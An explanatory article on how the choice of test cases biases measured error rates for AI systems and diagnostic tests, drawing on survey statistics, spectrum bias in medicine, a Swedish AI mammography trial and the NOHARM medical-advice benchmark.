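# How case selection in AI evaluations shapes conclusions about deployment safety

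## What a test error rate says about deployment

Organisations that build or buy AI systems usually judge them by running them on a set of test cases, comparing each output with an agreed correct answer and reporting the share that were wrong. Hospitals test diagnostic software this way, as AI companies do chatbots and agents. The error rate then helps them decide whether to release a system and how closely people should check its work on cases nobody has tested. It is a fair guide to those cases only if the test cases resemble them, but people who assemble tests often choose cases because they are hard, recent, cheap to label or already examined by a specialist. Each of these preferences can make the test error rate differ from the one users will encounter.

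A test error rate alone does not show how often a system will err in use. If a system errs on 11% of test cases, its error rate in use could be a third of that or well above it, depending on how the cases were selected.

### Cases, populations and mixes

A *case* is one unit of testing: a patient, a question, a conversation or a task for an AI agent. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) describe every AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each case, with each cell showing how that system did on that case. The table includes only the tested cases, but a safety claim covers the *target population*, which is all the cases the system will meet in the use the claim is about. The same chatbot has one target population as a homework helper and another on a hospital's website.

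Much of the target population consists of future cases, which testers cannot sample. They draw instead on a *sampling frame*, a list or stream of available cases, such as one hospital's archive of scans or a month of logged conversations. A frame leaves out some cases, such as those of patients who went to another hospital or users who turned logging off. The *case mix* of a test set is the share of each kind of case in it, and it can differ from the case mix in deployment. The *deployment error rate* is the share of cases in the target population that the system gets wrong.

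Describing systems that look for a disease or a behaviour requires three more terms, all from medicine. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, *specificity* is the share of disease-free cases that it clears, and *prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the disease. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a test set where half the patients are ill, it errs on 7.5% of them, and about 95% of the patients it flags are ill. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, it errs on 5.25%, and only about 49% of the patients it flags are ill. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, so the drop from 95% to 49% comes entirely from the change in prevalence, which is one part of the case mix.

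### A worked example

If 90% of deployment cases are routine and 10% are complex, and the system errs on 2% of routine cases and 20% of complex ones, its deployment error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

A tester who wants to examine complex cases closely builds a test set that is half routine and half complex. The error rate on it is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. This is nearly three times the error rate users encounter, even though the graders scored every case correctly and the system performs as well on each kind of case in deployment as it did in the test.

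A test can meet the usual statistical conditions and still have this problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes the empirical error, the average over the test set, from the expected error, the average over the whole distribution that the test cases came from. (The US standards institute NIST draws a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.) According to the paper, the empirical error can stand in for the expected error if the test data are independent of the model (for instance, it wasn't trained on them), the cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A half-and-half test can meet all these conditions, and its 11% is then a sound estimate of the expected error when half of all cases are complex. But the conditions don't require the system to face that same mix of cases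 in deployment.

### The general rule

The gap in the example is an instance of a formula that holds for any way of choosing cases. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that case $x$ enters the test, and $e(x)$ the probability that the system errs on it. Write $E$ for an average over the target population, so that the deployment error rate is $E[e]$. Each case counts in the test in proportion to its chance of getting in, which makes the expected test error rate $E[s\,e]/E[s]$. Subtracting one from the other gives

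$$\frac{E[s\,e]}{E[s]} - E[e] \;=\; \frac{E[s\,e]-E[s]\,E[e]}{E[s]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)}{E[s]}.$$

The covariance is positive when cases with a better-than-average chance of entering the test also tend to have a higher-than-average chance of error.

Suppose the target population has 10,000 cases and the test has 1,000. The tester takes 500 of the 9,000 routine cases, so $s$ is 0.056 for each of them, and 500 of the 1,000 complex cases, so $s$ is 0.5 for each of those. The average of $s$ is 0.1, and the average of $s \times e$ is 0.9 × 0.056 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.011. The covariance is therefore 0.011 − 0.1 × 0.038 = 0.0072. Dividing it by the average of $s$ gives 0.072, which is the 7.2-point difference between the 3.8% error rate in the target population and the 11% error rate on the test.

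Survey statisticians have long used this formula for people who do not answer questionnaires. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, gives it with the probability of responding in the place of $s$. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces the probability with a plain record of which cases got in, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula then becomes an exact identity that needs no assumptions about how anyone collected the data. Meng splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

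$$\text{error} \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity being measured, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that quantity across the population. For the half-and-half test, the product is roughly 0.126 × 3 × 0.191, which is again 0.072. A correlation of 0.126, which most analysts would call weak, was enough to nearly triple the error rate.

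Case selection does not bias the test error rate if it is unrelated to error. If a tester keeps only cases with even record numbers, or only those from Tuesdays, and the system errs just as often on these as on the others, the covariance is zero and the test error rate is right on average. A test set can look quite unlike deployment and still give the right rate, as long as the differences are in features that do not affect errors. Tourangeau points out that in surveys, the same set of respondents can give a good estimate for one question and a bad one for the next. Similarly, in AI testing, the same cases can be a fair sample for one system and a skewed one for another, because $e$ depends on the system.

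The mix of cases in a test can make the error rate look higher or lower than it will be in deployment, and an error rate that looks too low is more dangerous for a safety claim. The test with equal numbers of routine and complex cases made this system look worse than it is. But if testers drop cases that are slow to label, they could easily end up with 99 routine cases for every complex one. That test set would show an error rate of about 2.2%, when the true rate is 3.8%.

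The size of the shift for real models depends on how unevenly they fail. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pools questions from 54 standard public benchmarks and draws sets of 1,000 in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and in the subject proportions of two well-known benchmarks. Across 15 open-weight models, the choice of sampling method changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and by 7.25 at most. Subject proportions differ this much in practice. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MMLU, though evaluators use both to summarise general ability.

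### Why a larger test does not help

Collecting more cases in the same proportions reduces *sampling error*, the chance variation that comes from which particular cases are in the test, but it doesn't shrink anything in the formula. With 1,000 cases split half and half, a 95% confidence interval around 11% runs from about 9% to 13%. With 100,000 cases split the same way, it runs from 10.8% to 11.2%. The true rate of 3.8% lies outside both intervals.

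Meng calls this the big data paradox and gives an extreme case from the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between answering a large survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a defect that small, the stated preferences of 2.3 million people would estimate Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400. By the same yardstick, mean squared error, the 1,000-case half-and-half test is worth about seven randomly chosen cases as an estimate of the deployment error rate. (Seven cases would usually contain no errors at all, which gives an idea of how poor an estimate that is.)

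The same thing happened with vaccination figures in India in 2021, where researchers could check two surveys against the official record of first doses. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a non-random survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated uptake by 37% on average. A designed survey about a tenth of the size was off by 14%.

A tester also cannot detect the problem by studying the test set more closely. It contains only the cases that were selected, so it gives no direct information about how the system would have handled the cases left out. Meng notes that if the sample revealed the correlation, one could calculate the exact error from the sample alone, which is impossible without knowing or assuming something about how the selection worked. That knowledge has to come from outside the test set: the case mix in deployment,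 a log of what the testers discarded, or a later count of real errors.

Sampling error can be severe even after the bias is removed. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) compared two simple models that predict house prices in California, one with a typical error of about $200,000 and the other with $74,000. They estimated each model's error from random samples of 2,000 districts. Averaged over 50,000 repetitions, the estimates were almost exactly right, yet in about 75% of the repetitions the worse model had the lower estimated error. This can happen only if a minority of samples contain enormous errors.

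### Three purposes of testing

People test AI systems to find failures, to compare systems and to estimate the error rate in deployment. These purposes call for different cases, so a test that suits one can be badly skewed for another.

A test skewed toward complex cases is better for finding failures. A random 1,000 cases from deployment would contain about 100 complex ones and produce about 38 errors, 20 of them on complex cases. The half-and-half test produces 110 errors, 100 of them on complex cases, which gives engineers far more to study. A *stress test* takes this further by using cases chosen to provoke failure. It shows what can go wrong but not how often it will. Truong and Koyejo treat red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system, as a form of measurement that targets the attack success rate and has its own conditions for a fair comparison.

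A comparison between systems can survive a skewed test, since the skew affects both. But it does not affect them equally if they fail in different places. Put a second system beside the one in the example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on routine cases | 2% | 4% |
| Error on complex cases | 20% | 10% |
| Error on the half-and-half test | 11% | 7% |
| Error in deployment (90% routine) | 3.8% | 4.6% |

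B's error rate is four points lower than A's on the test but 0.8 points higher in deployment. B is the better choice if complex cases make up more than a sixth of the total, and A is if they make up less. The covariance rule also applies to this comparison if $e$ is replaced by the difference between the two systems' error probabilities. If A is worse than B by the same number of points on every kind of case, this difference is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the test shows the true gap. If A is worse on every kind of case but by varying amounts, the test can misstate the size of the gap, but changing the mix of those kinds will not reverse the order.

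Rankings of language models mostly stay the same when the test questions change, except where the scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored several hundred models on five benchmarks. They kept only the half of the questions that least favoured any one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, and kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. Of all comparisons between models of different families, 2.5% to 4.2% reversed. Among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed on four of the benchmarks. Some of that is due to the shorter test, because random halves with the same make-up reversed 11% to 25% of those pairs. On the fifth benchmark, the random halves reversed as many pairs as the chosen half did.

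Larger changes in the case mix affect model rankings more. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. The researchers also built a test to fit a legal chatbot, and a different model came first on it than on the general-purpose mix. A buyer choosing between two close systems therefore has reason to care about the case mix, even if the absolute error rate doesn't matter to them.

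Estimating a deployment error rate is the most demanding purpose, because the rate itself has to be right. Either the test cases must represent real use, as OpenAI's deployment simulation aims to do for chatbots, or the tester must know how they differ from it. In the worked example, anyone who knows that 90% of deployment cases are routine can calculate the 3.8% deployment error rate from the half-and-half test, but only if the report gives the 2% and 20% error rates separately and not just the combined 11%.

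Binette and Reiter propose that evaluators follow clinical trial practice and state four things about the quantity they are estimating: the metric, the population, how they will acquire the data (including how they will handle missing or disputed labels), and how they will combine the results. The statement "errs on 11% of cases" gives the metric and implies a plain average, but it leaves out the population and how the cases were collected, which a reader needs to predict what users will see.

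Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that how well a benchmark result supports a claim depends on what the claim covers. A result can strongly support a prediction about more questions written to the same template but barely support one about open-ended professional work, and adding questions from that template does not solve this problem. For example, vendors advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. That result refutes the advertisement regardless of the mix of queries, but whether a law firm should expect 17% in its own work depends on how closely its queries resemble those in the evaluation.

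## Spectrum bias: how the mix of patients changes measured accuracy

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because a hospital adopting a diagnostic test usually has to rely on accuracy figures from other people's patients. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that such figures can mislead when a study includes too narrow a range of people, with or without the disease. If the diseased patients are mostly very sick, the test finds nearly all of them and its sensitivity looks high. If the people without the disease are in excellent health, little about them could cause a false positive, so specificity looks high too. Researchers came to call this *spectrum bias*. It arises when the patients in a study differ in severity or type from those who get the test in practice.

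Spectrum bias happens because most diseases come in degrees, while a test result is usually yes or no. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use the example of diabetes, which has a cut-off for fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol per litre. An error of 0.5 mmol per litre can misclassify someone whose true level is 6.8 or 7.2, but not someone at 5 or 12. The error rate therefore depends on the share of the sample near the cut-off. Other illnesses also cause false alarms. Heart failure raises the level of the hormone B-type natriuretic peptide, but so can kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs. A blood test for the hormone will therefore look more specific among healthy volunteers than on a hospital ward.

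The covariance rule gives the direction of the bias. Severely ill patients are more likely than average to enter such a study, and the test is less likely than average to miss them, so the study understates the share of diseased people the test misses.

### A system that moves from hospital to screening

Suppose an AI system reads chest scans and detects 95% of advanced lung cancers but only 60% of early ones. A hospital tests it on cancer patients from its own wards, 80% of whom have advanced disease, and measures a sensitivity of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. In a screening programme where 20% of cancers are advanced, the same system has a sensitivity of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

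The other half of the hospital's test set consists of healthy volunteers, and the system clears 95% of them. People who come for screening include some with scars from old infections, and the system clears only 90% of those without cancer. About 1% of the people screened have cancer. For every 10,000 people, the results would be:

| | Hospital test set | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 1% |
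| Sensitivity | 88% | 67% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Cancers found | 4,400 | 67 |
| Cancers missed | 600 | 33 |
| False alarms | 250 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 95% | 6% |

Most of the fall from 95% to 6% in the share of alarms that are true is due to prevalence. If the hospital's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same in screening, 15% of alarms would have been true. A buyer who knew the prevalence could work that out in advance, but would still expect 12 missed cancers and 495 false alarms per 10,000 people. The programme will actually have 33 and 990. The overall error rate hardly reflects this problem, because it rises only from 8.5% in the test set to 10.2% in screening, where false alarms vastly outnumber missed cancers.

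According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test that moves from a high-prevalence group to a low-prevalence one typically loses sensitivity but gains specificity. In a hospital study of people with suspected disease, those without it often have symptoms or another illness, which makes them more likely to get a false positive than the general public. Whether a study overstates or understates specificity in screening depends on who its disease-free participants were.

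### Separate recruitment and consecutive enrolment

The hospital in the example ran a *case-control* study, in which researchers recruit people who have the disease from one source and people who don't from another. This is quick and guarantees enough diseased patients. But UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, explains that such a study starts with people whose disease status is already known, so it tends to include those whose status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. The researchers also set the ratio of cases to controls, so they cannot measure what share of alarms would be correct in actual use.

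In *consecutive enrolment*, researchers take every eligible patient with suspected disease who arrives during a set period and give them all both the new test and the best available confirming test. (Giving only some patients the confirming test can cause verification bias, a separate problem.) Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that this stops researchers from choosing which eligible patients to include. In their example, ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, scans by emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89% when researchers enrolled patients consecutively. Studies that did not enrol consecutively found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they left out patients who were difficult to scan or had ambiguous results. Because these were different studies, selection may not explain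 the whole gap.

Usher-Smith and colleagues used a simulation to isolate the effect of the patient mix. They gave each simulated person a true value of some trait, added measurement error, and compared two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, the trait varied smoothly, with many people close to the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, as they might in a case-control study, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Prevalence was the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference.

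They also give the example of a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One hypothetical study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tests a cross-section of the general population and finds 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first study and a 50% chance according to the second. A doctor who trusted the first study would greatly underestimate how many patients were getting antibiotics they didn't need.

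### How large the inflation has been

Two large reviews measured the inflation in real studies by comparing studies of the same test that had recruited patients in different ways. Both combined sensitivity and specificity into a single number, the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. The reviewers estimated how many times higher this ratio was, on average, in studies with a given design flaw than in studies without it. A relative odds ratio above 1 means that the flawed studies make the test look better. A relative odds ratio of 3 would make the 80% test look like one with 87% sensitivity and specificity.

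Lijmer and colleagues (1999) analysed 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. Studies that recruited diseased people and a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) then examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. They split the case-control studies into two kinds. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a relative odds ratio of 4.9, but there were only five of them and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The other 37 case-control studies had a relative odds ratio of 1.1, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.4.

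The later review does not firmly confirm the threefold figure. It suggests that recruiting cases and controls separately biases results most when the cases are severe and the controls healthy, but the data were too limited to establish this. The reviews disagree partly because Lijmer's group assumed statistically that a flaw has the same effect on every test, while Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary between tests. This gave Rutjes and colleagues wider confidence intervals even though they had more studies.

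The reviews also differ on consecutive enrolment. Lijmer's group found no average effect from skipping it, while Rutjes and colleagues found a relative ratio of 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1). Rutjes and colleagues suggest the results may be mixed because some researchers leave out complicated patients, which makes a test look better, while others leave out obvious cases because the confirming test is expensive or invasive, which makes it look worse. Pavlou and colleagues describe the 1.5 as a 50% overestimate of accuracy, but it would make a test that is 80% accurate look only 83% accurate.

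Both hypothetical examples above are more extreme than these averages. The lung cancer system's odds ratio falls by a factor of 7.6 from hospital to screening, and the infection test's differs by a factor of about 35 between the two studies. Gaps this large are possible, but a reader who knows only that a study used a case-control design shouldn't assume one.

### Whether it is a bias or a real difference

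Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term *spectrum effect* because a test's performance really does differ between groups. A sensitivity of 88% among hospital patients may be accurate for them, but it is a mistake to apply it to other groups. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence.

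In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call it a spectrum effect when sensitivity or specificity varies between groups of patients, and a spectrum bias when that variation also changes what a test result implies about a patient. They measure what a result implies with *likelihood ratios*. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, does the same for a negative result.

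They applied this to 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. Every woman also had a colposcopy, the confirming examination, with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Some had come for routine screening, and others to a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear.

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence of cancer or precancerous changes | 5% | 62% |
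| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Sensitivity was lower and specificity higher at screening, as is usual when a test moves from suspected patients to the public. A woman with a positive smear at routine screening had about a 40% chance of disease, but a doctor using the clinic's likelihood ratio would have estimated 12%. Pooling the two groups doesn't help much either. Four in five of the diseased women came from the clinic, so the pooled sensitivity is about 88%, well above the 70% at screening.

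Elie and Coste then used regression models to separate the effects of the setting, the woman's age and human papillomavirus (HPV) infection on the test. When pathologists read the smears in the ordinary way, all three affected sensitivity or specificity, but only the setting and HPV changed the likelihood ratios. By Elie and Coste's definitions, age had a spectrum effect but caused no spectrum bias. When pathologists read the smears without knowing the clinical history, the setting no longer changed the likelihood ratios once the model accounted for HPV and age, so some of the apparent difference between the two groups of women had come from what the pathologists knew about them.

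The distinction between an effect and a bias is less sharp than it looks, however. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, since specificity equals (LR⁺ − 1)/(LR⁺ − LR⁻), where LR⁺ and LR⁻ are the positive and negative ratios. If sensitivity or specificity differs between two groups, at least one likelihood ratio must differ too. An effect without a bias can therefore only mean that the likelihood ratios changed too little to matter or for the study to detect. Before any adjustment, the positive ratio was 11.7 in women under 35 and 6.8 in older women.

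For a claim about deployment, naming the population matters more than choosing between the two words. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity is incomplete because it doesn't specify which population the diseased people belong to. To know how many cases a system will miss, evaluators need its sensitivity in the population where it will be deployed, whether or not the likelihood ratios are stable.

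### Test sets for imaging AI

Developers of imaging AI often start with case-control sets because the disease is rare. If eight in every thousand women screened have breast cancer, a random sample needs about 12,500 mammograms to include 100 cancers. Pavlou and colleagues warn that case-control sets divide patients cleanly into sick and healthy, leaving out those with other conditions that resemble the disease, and can inflate an algorithm's measured performance.

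Some evidence from breast screening suggests that how AI compares with radiologists depends on the type of study. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a systematic review of 16 studies that compared the two. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. In reader studies, where radiologists interpret a prepared set of images, AI scored 0.87 on standard digital mammograms and radiologists scored 0.81. The two performed about equally well when researchers compared AI with the original readings for consecutive women in screening programmes. The mix of cases may not be the only reason for the difference, since radiologists may also read differently in an experiment than at work.

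*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study from Norway, gives a more direct measurement because it applied the same software to two kinds of cancer. The software scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its newest version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 44.5% of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. A test set that took its cancers only from screening records would give a figure of 93.5%. If a quarter of its cancers were interval cancers, the figure would be about 81%. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram, so the software's mistakes may not fully explain the 44.5% figure.

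Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays has the same weakness. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, reviewed 66 studies and caution that vendors' own datasets may contain a larger share of obvious disease, or images taken under ideal conditions. They also describe which people are hard to classify, which shows why testing this software on healthy controls would overstate its accuracy. People with past tuberculosis or chronic lung disease can get high scores without having active tuberculosis, while people with HIV and older people may have it without the typical signs. The World Health Organization advises programmes to run a short study on their own screening population to check that the chosen cut-off reaches the sensitivity they want and to see how many people would be sent for further testing.

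Case-control studies do not always inflate accuracy. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of a laboratory test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in spinal tissue. When they removed four studies that had used separate control groups, sensitivity rose slightly, from 77% to 80%, and specificity fell from 100% to 99%.

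One plausible reason is that the test detects something people without tuberculosis rarely have in their spines, whether they are healthy or have another back disease, so the choice of controls makes little difference to specificity. On an X-ray, by contrast, scars and other lung diseases can look like tuberculosis. But there were only five studies, and the 95% interval for the new sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a sizeable effect. The choice of confirming test mattered far more here. In the studies that relied on bacterial culture alone, pooled specificity was 62%, probably in part because culture misses some true infections.

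### A trial in the screening population

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI on the women who actually came for breast screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, sent high-scoring ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and supported the radiologists' decisions, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

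To calculate sensitivity, the researchers needed to know how many cancers screening had missed, so they followed the women and counted interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer (2026).

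HealthDay reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which works out to about 82 women and 93 women. The 12% difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore showed that AI support was no worse than standard reading by this measure, within the margin the researchers had set, but it did not show that AI support was better.

Because these were ordinary screening participants, we can calculate the share of alarms that were true directly from the results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. A specificity of 98.5% means about 15 false alarms per 1,000, so about 30% of the alarms were true.

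*ESR Essentials* describes a reader study in which radiologists with AI support had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. At those rates, only about 3% of alarms in the Swedish programme would have been true. The study would therefore have made screening look far worse than it is, whereas the usual worry is that case-control studies make it look better. Reader studies often include many difficult images, but the mix of cases is probably only part of the explanation, because their radiologists also don't have to call anyone back for more tests.

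Enrolling the screening population gives a trial the right case mix for that programme at that time, because early and advanced cancers, and easy and difficult mammograms, appear in the proportions that its radiologists face. Randomisation makes the two groups alike so that the comparison between them is fair, but it does not correct the case mix, so a randomised trial on an enriched set of patients would still give the wrong sensitivity for screening.

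Other countries cannot simply adopt the Swedish figures. Diagnostic Imaging reports that sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, so a country with more such women should expect lower overall sensitivity, other things being equal. Screening programmes also differ in how readily they recall women. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of the Swedish trial, in which the programme recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 cases from five other screening services, where AI alone would have recalled 6.5% of women and the first human reader 5.5%. These rates come from a different way of working and count single readings before any second opinion, so they are not directly comparable with the Swedish rates. The AI performed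 consistently across the five services, which is some evidence that its accuracy can carry over to other programmes.

The benefit of AI support also depends on what it replaces. The Swedish trial compared it with reading by two radiologists, so it doesn't show how much AI would help where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The benefit may also depend on the software version. The Norwegian researchers compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Version 2.1 gave it to more of them, but did no better on interval cancers.

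## Referral and verification: when an earlier decision chooses the cases

The Swedish trial could enrol women as they came for screening. Most test sets instead come from existing records, where someone has usually already made a decision about each case. A doctor may have found the case puzzling enough to refer it to a specialist, or a scan may have looked suspicious enough to justify a biopsy. Referral decisions affect which cases a tester can find, and decisions about confirming tests affect which of those cases have a known correct answer.

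### From 4,356 consultations to 100 cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often language models give medical advice that could seriously hurt a patient. Their benchmark, NOHARM, consists of 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care as electronic consultations (eConsults). In an eConsult, the doctor writes a question about a patient, and the specialist reads the chart and replies without an appointment.

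The researchers started from 4,356 eConsults from 2023 and 2024. An earlier version of the paper starts from 16,399, the size of the whole database before they removed older consultations and those without a specialist's reply. They picked ten of the most frequently consulted specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology. Three physicians then read the questions and replies and selected 149 candidate cases with enough detail and clinical significance, trying to vary the topics within each specialty.

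Several specialists reviewed each candidate case independently, and one rejection was enough to exclude it. The final set has ten cases per specialty, regardless of how many questions each specialty receives. About one in 44 of the recent consultations became a test case. In 61% of the test cases, the reviewers changed what the doctor had sent by adjusting the recommendations or adding missing details, partly to remove practices specific to one hospital.

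For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated how much harm each action could cause if taken or omitted. A model's answer counts as potentially severely harmful if it contains at least one error that all three physicians rated as severe, either recommending a dangerous action (a commission) or failing to recommend a necessary one (an omission).

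Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm. A hypothetical adviser that only reassured the patient would have reached 37%. Most of the models' severe errors were omissions. An answer fails if it leaves out a single critical test, even though the doctor reading it might have ordered that test anyway. The model also answers only once, so it cannot look at the chart or respond to a follow-up question.

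The results depend on the scoring as well as the cases. Doing nothing was severely harmful in about 29% of cases in the earlier version of the paper and 37% in the later one. Both versions use 100 consultations and 12,747 expert ratings, so the increase probably comes from changes in the scoring rather than in the cases.

The earlier version also reported the worst model's rate as 22.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.6% to 22.8%. That interval reflects how much the results varied when the researchers reran the same model on the same cases. It is too narrow to include the uncertainty from having only 100 cases. If those cases were a random sample of some larger group, the margin would be roughly six to eight points either way. Wu and colleagues now calculate their intervals by resampling the cases, which accounts for the small number of cases but not for how they were selected.

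### Whether referral makes the test harder

Wu and colleagues describe their cases as "generally reflecting low acuity but slightly perplexing problems". These two features push the severe-harm rate in opposite directions. A question that puzzled a generalist is probably harder than average for a model too, so the model will make more mistakes. But doctors send patients in immediate danger to an emergency department instead of writing an eConsult, so the remaining cases are mostly low-acuity and fewer of the mistakes could be severe.

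The 37% rate of severe harm from doing nothing helps separate the two effects. An adviser that never orders anything can do severe harm almost only by omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must include an action that is severely harmful to omit. In the other 63, a model could do severe harm only by recommending something dangerous. The table applies this to three groups of patients, and every figure in it except the 37% is hypothetical.

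| | Cases with a critical action | Share of those where the model misses it | Severe omissions, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM consultations | 37% | 30% | 11% |
| Straightforward primary care visits | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hospital inpatients | 80% | 20% | 16% |

On these assumptions, the benchmark would overstate the rate for straightforward visits more than twentyfold but understate it for inpatients. The model is less likely to miss any given critical action for inpatients than in the NOHARM consultations, but so many more inpatients need one that their rate is still higher.

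The later selection steps do not clearly bias the results in one direction either. Looking for clinically significant questions probably increased the share of cases in which something serious could go wrong. Requiring enough detail and adding missing information probably made the cases easier, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may have improved the performance of both models and physicians. Dropping cases that any specialist rejected could have raised or lowered the measured rate of severe errors. Cases on which experts disagree may be harder, but fewer errors in them would count as severe under a rule that requires all raters to agree.

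Referral also leaves out patients whose doctor did not realise there was a question to ask. If a doctor confidently mistakes a rare disease for a common one, the case never becomes an eConsult, so a benchmark built from eConsults cannot show whether a model would have caught the mistake. A model that a clinic runs on every visit would be used on such patients, while one that doctors consult only when puzzled mostly would not.

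Wu and colleagues state that their findings may not generalise to hospital inpatients or straightforward primary care visits, but that the cases probably resemble the questions physicians already put to AI. This argument is reasonable if the claim is about doctors seeking a second opinion, and for that use the eConsult archive is a better sampling frame than a set of exam questions. But doctors may ask a chatbot many easier questions that they would never send to a colleague, since they can get an answer at once without bothering anyone. The argument also applies better to the full 4,356 consultations than to the 100 cases physicians picked from them. Researchers could check how close the resemblance is by comparing the cases with a log of doctors' actual questions to AI tools.

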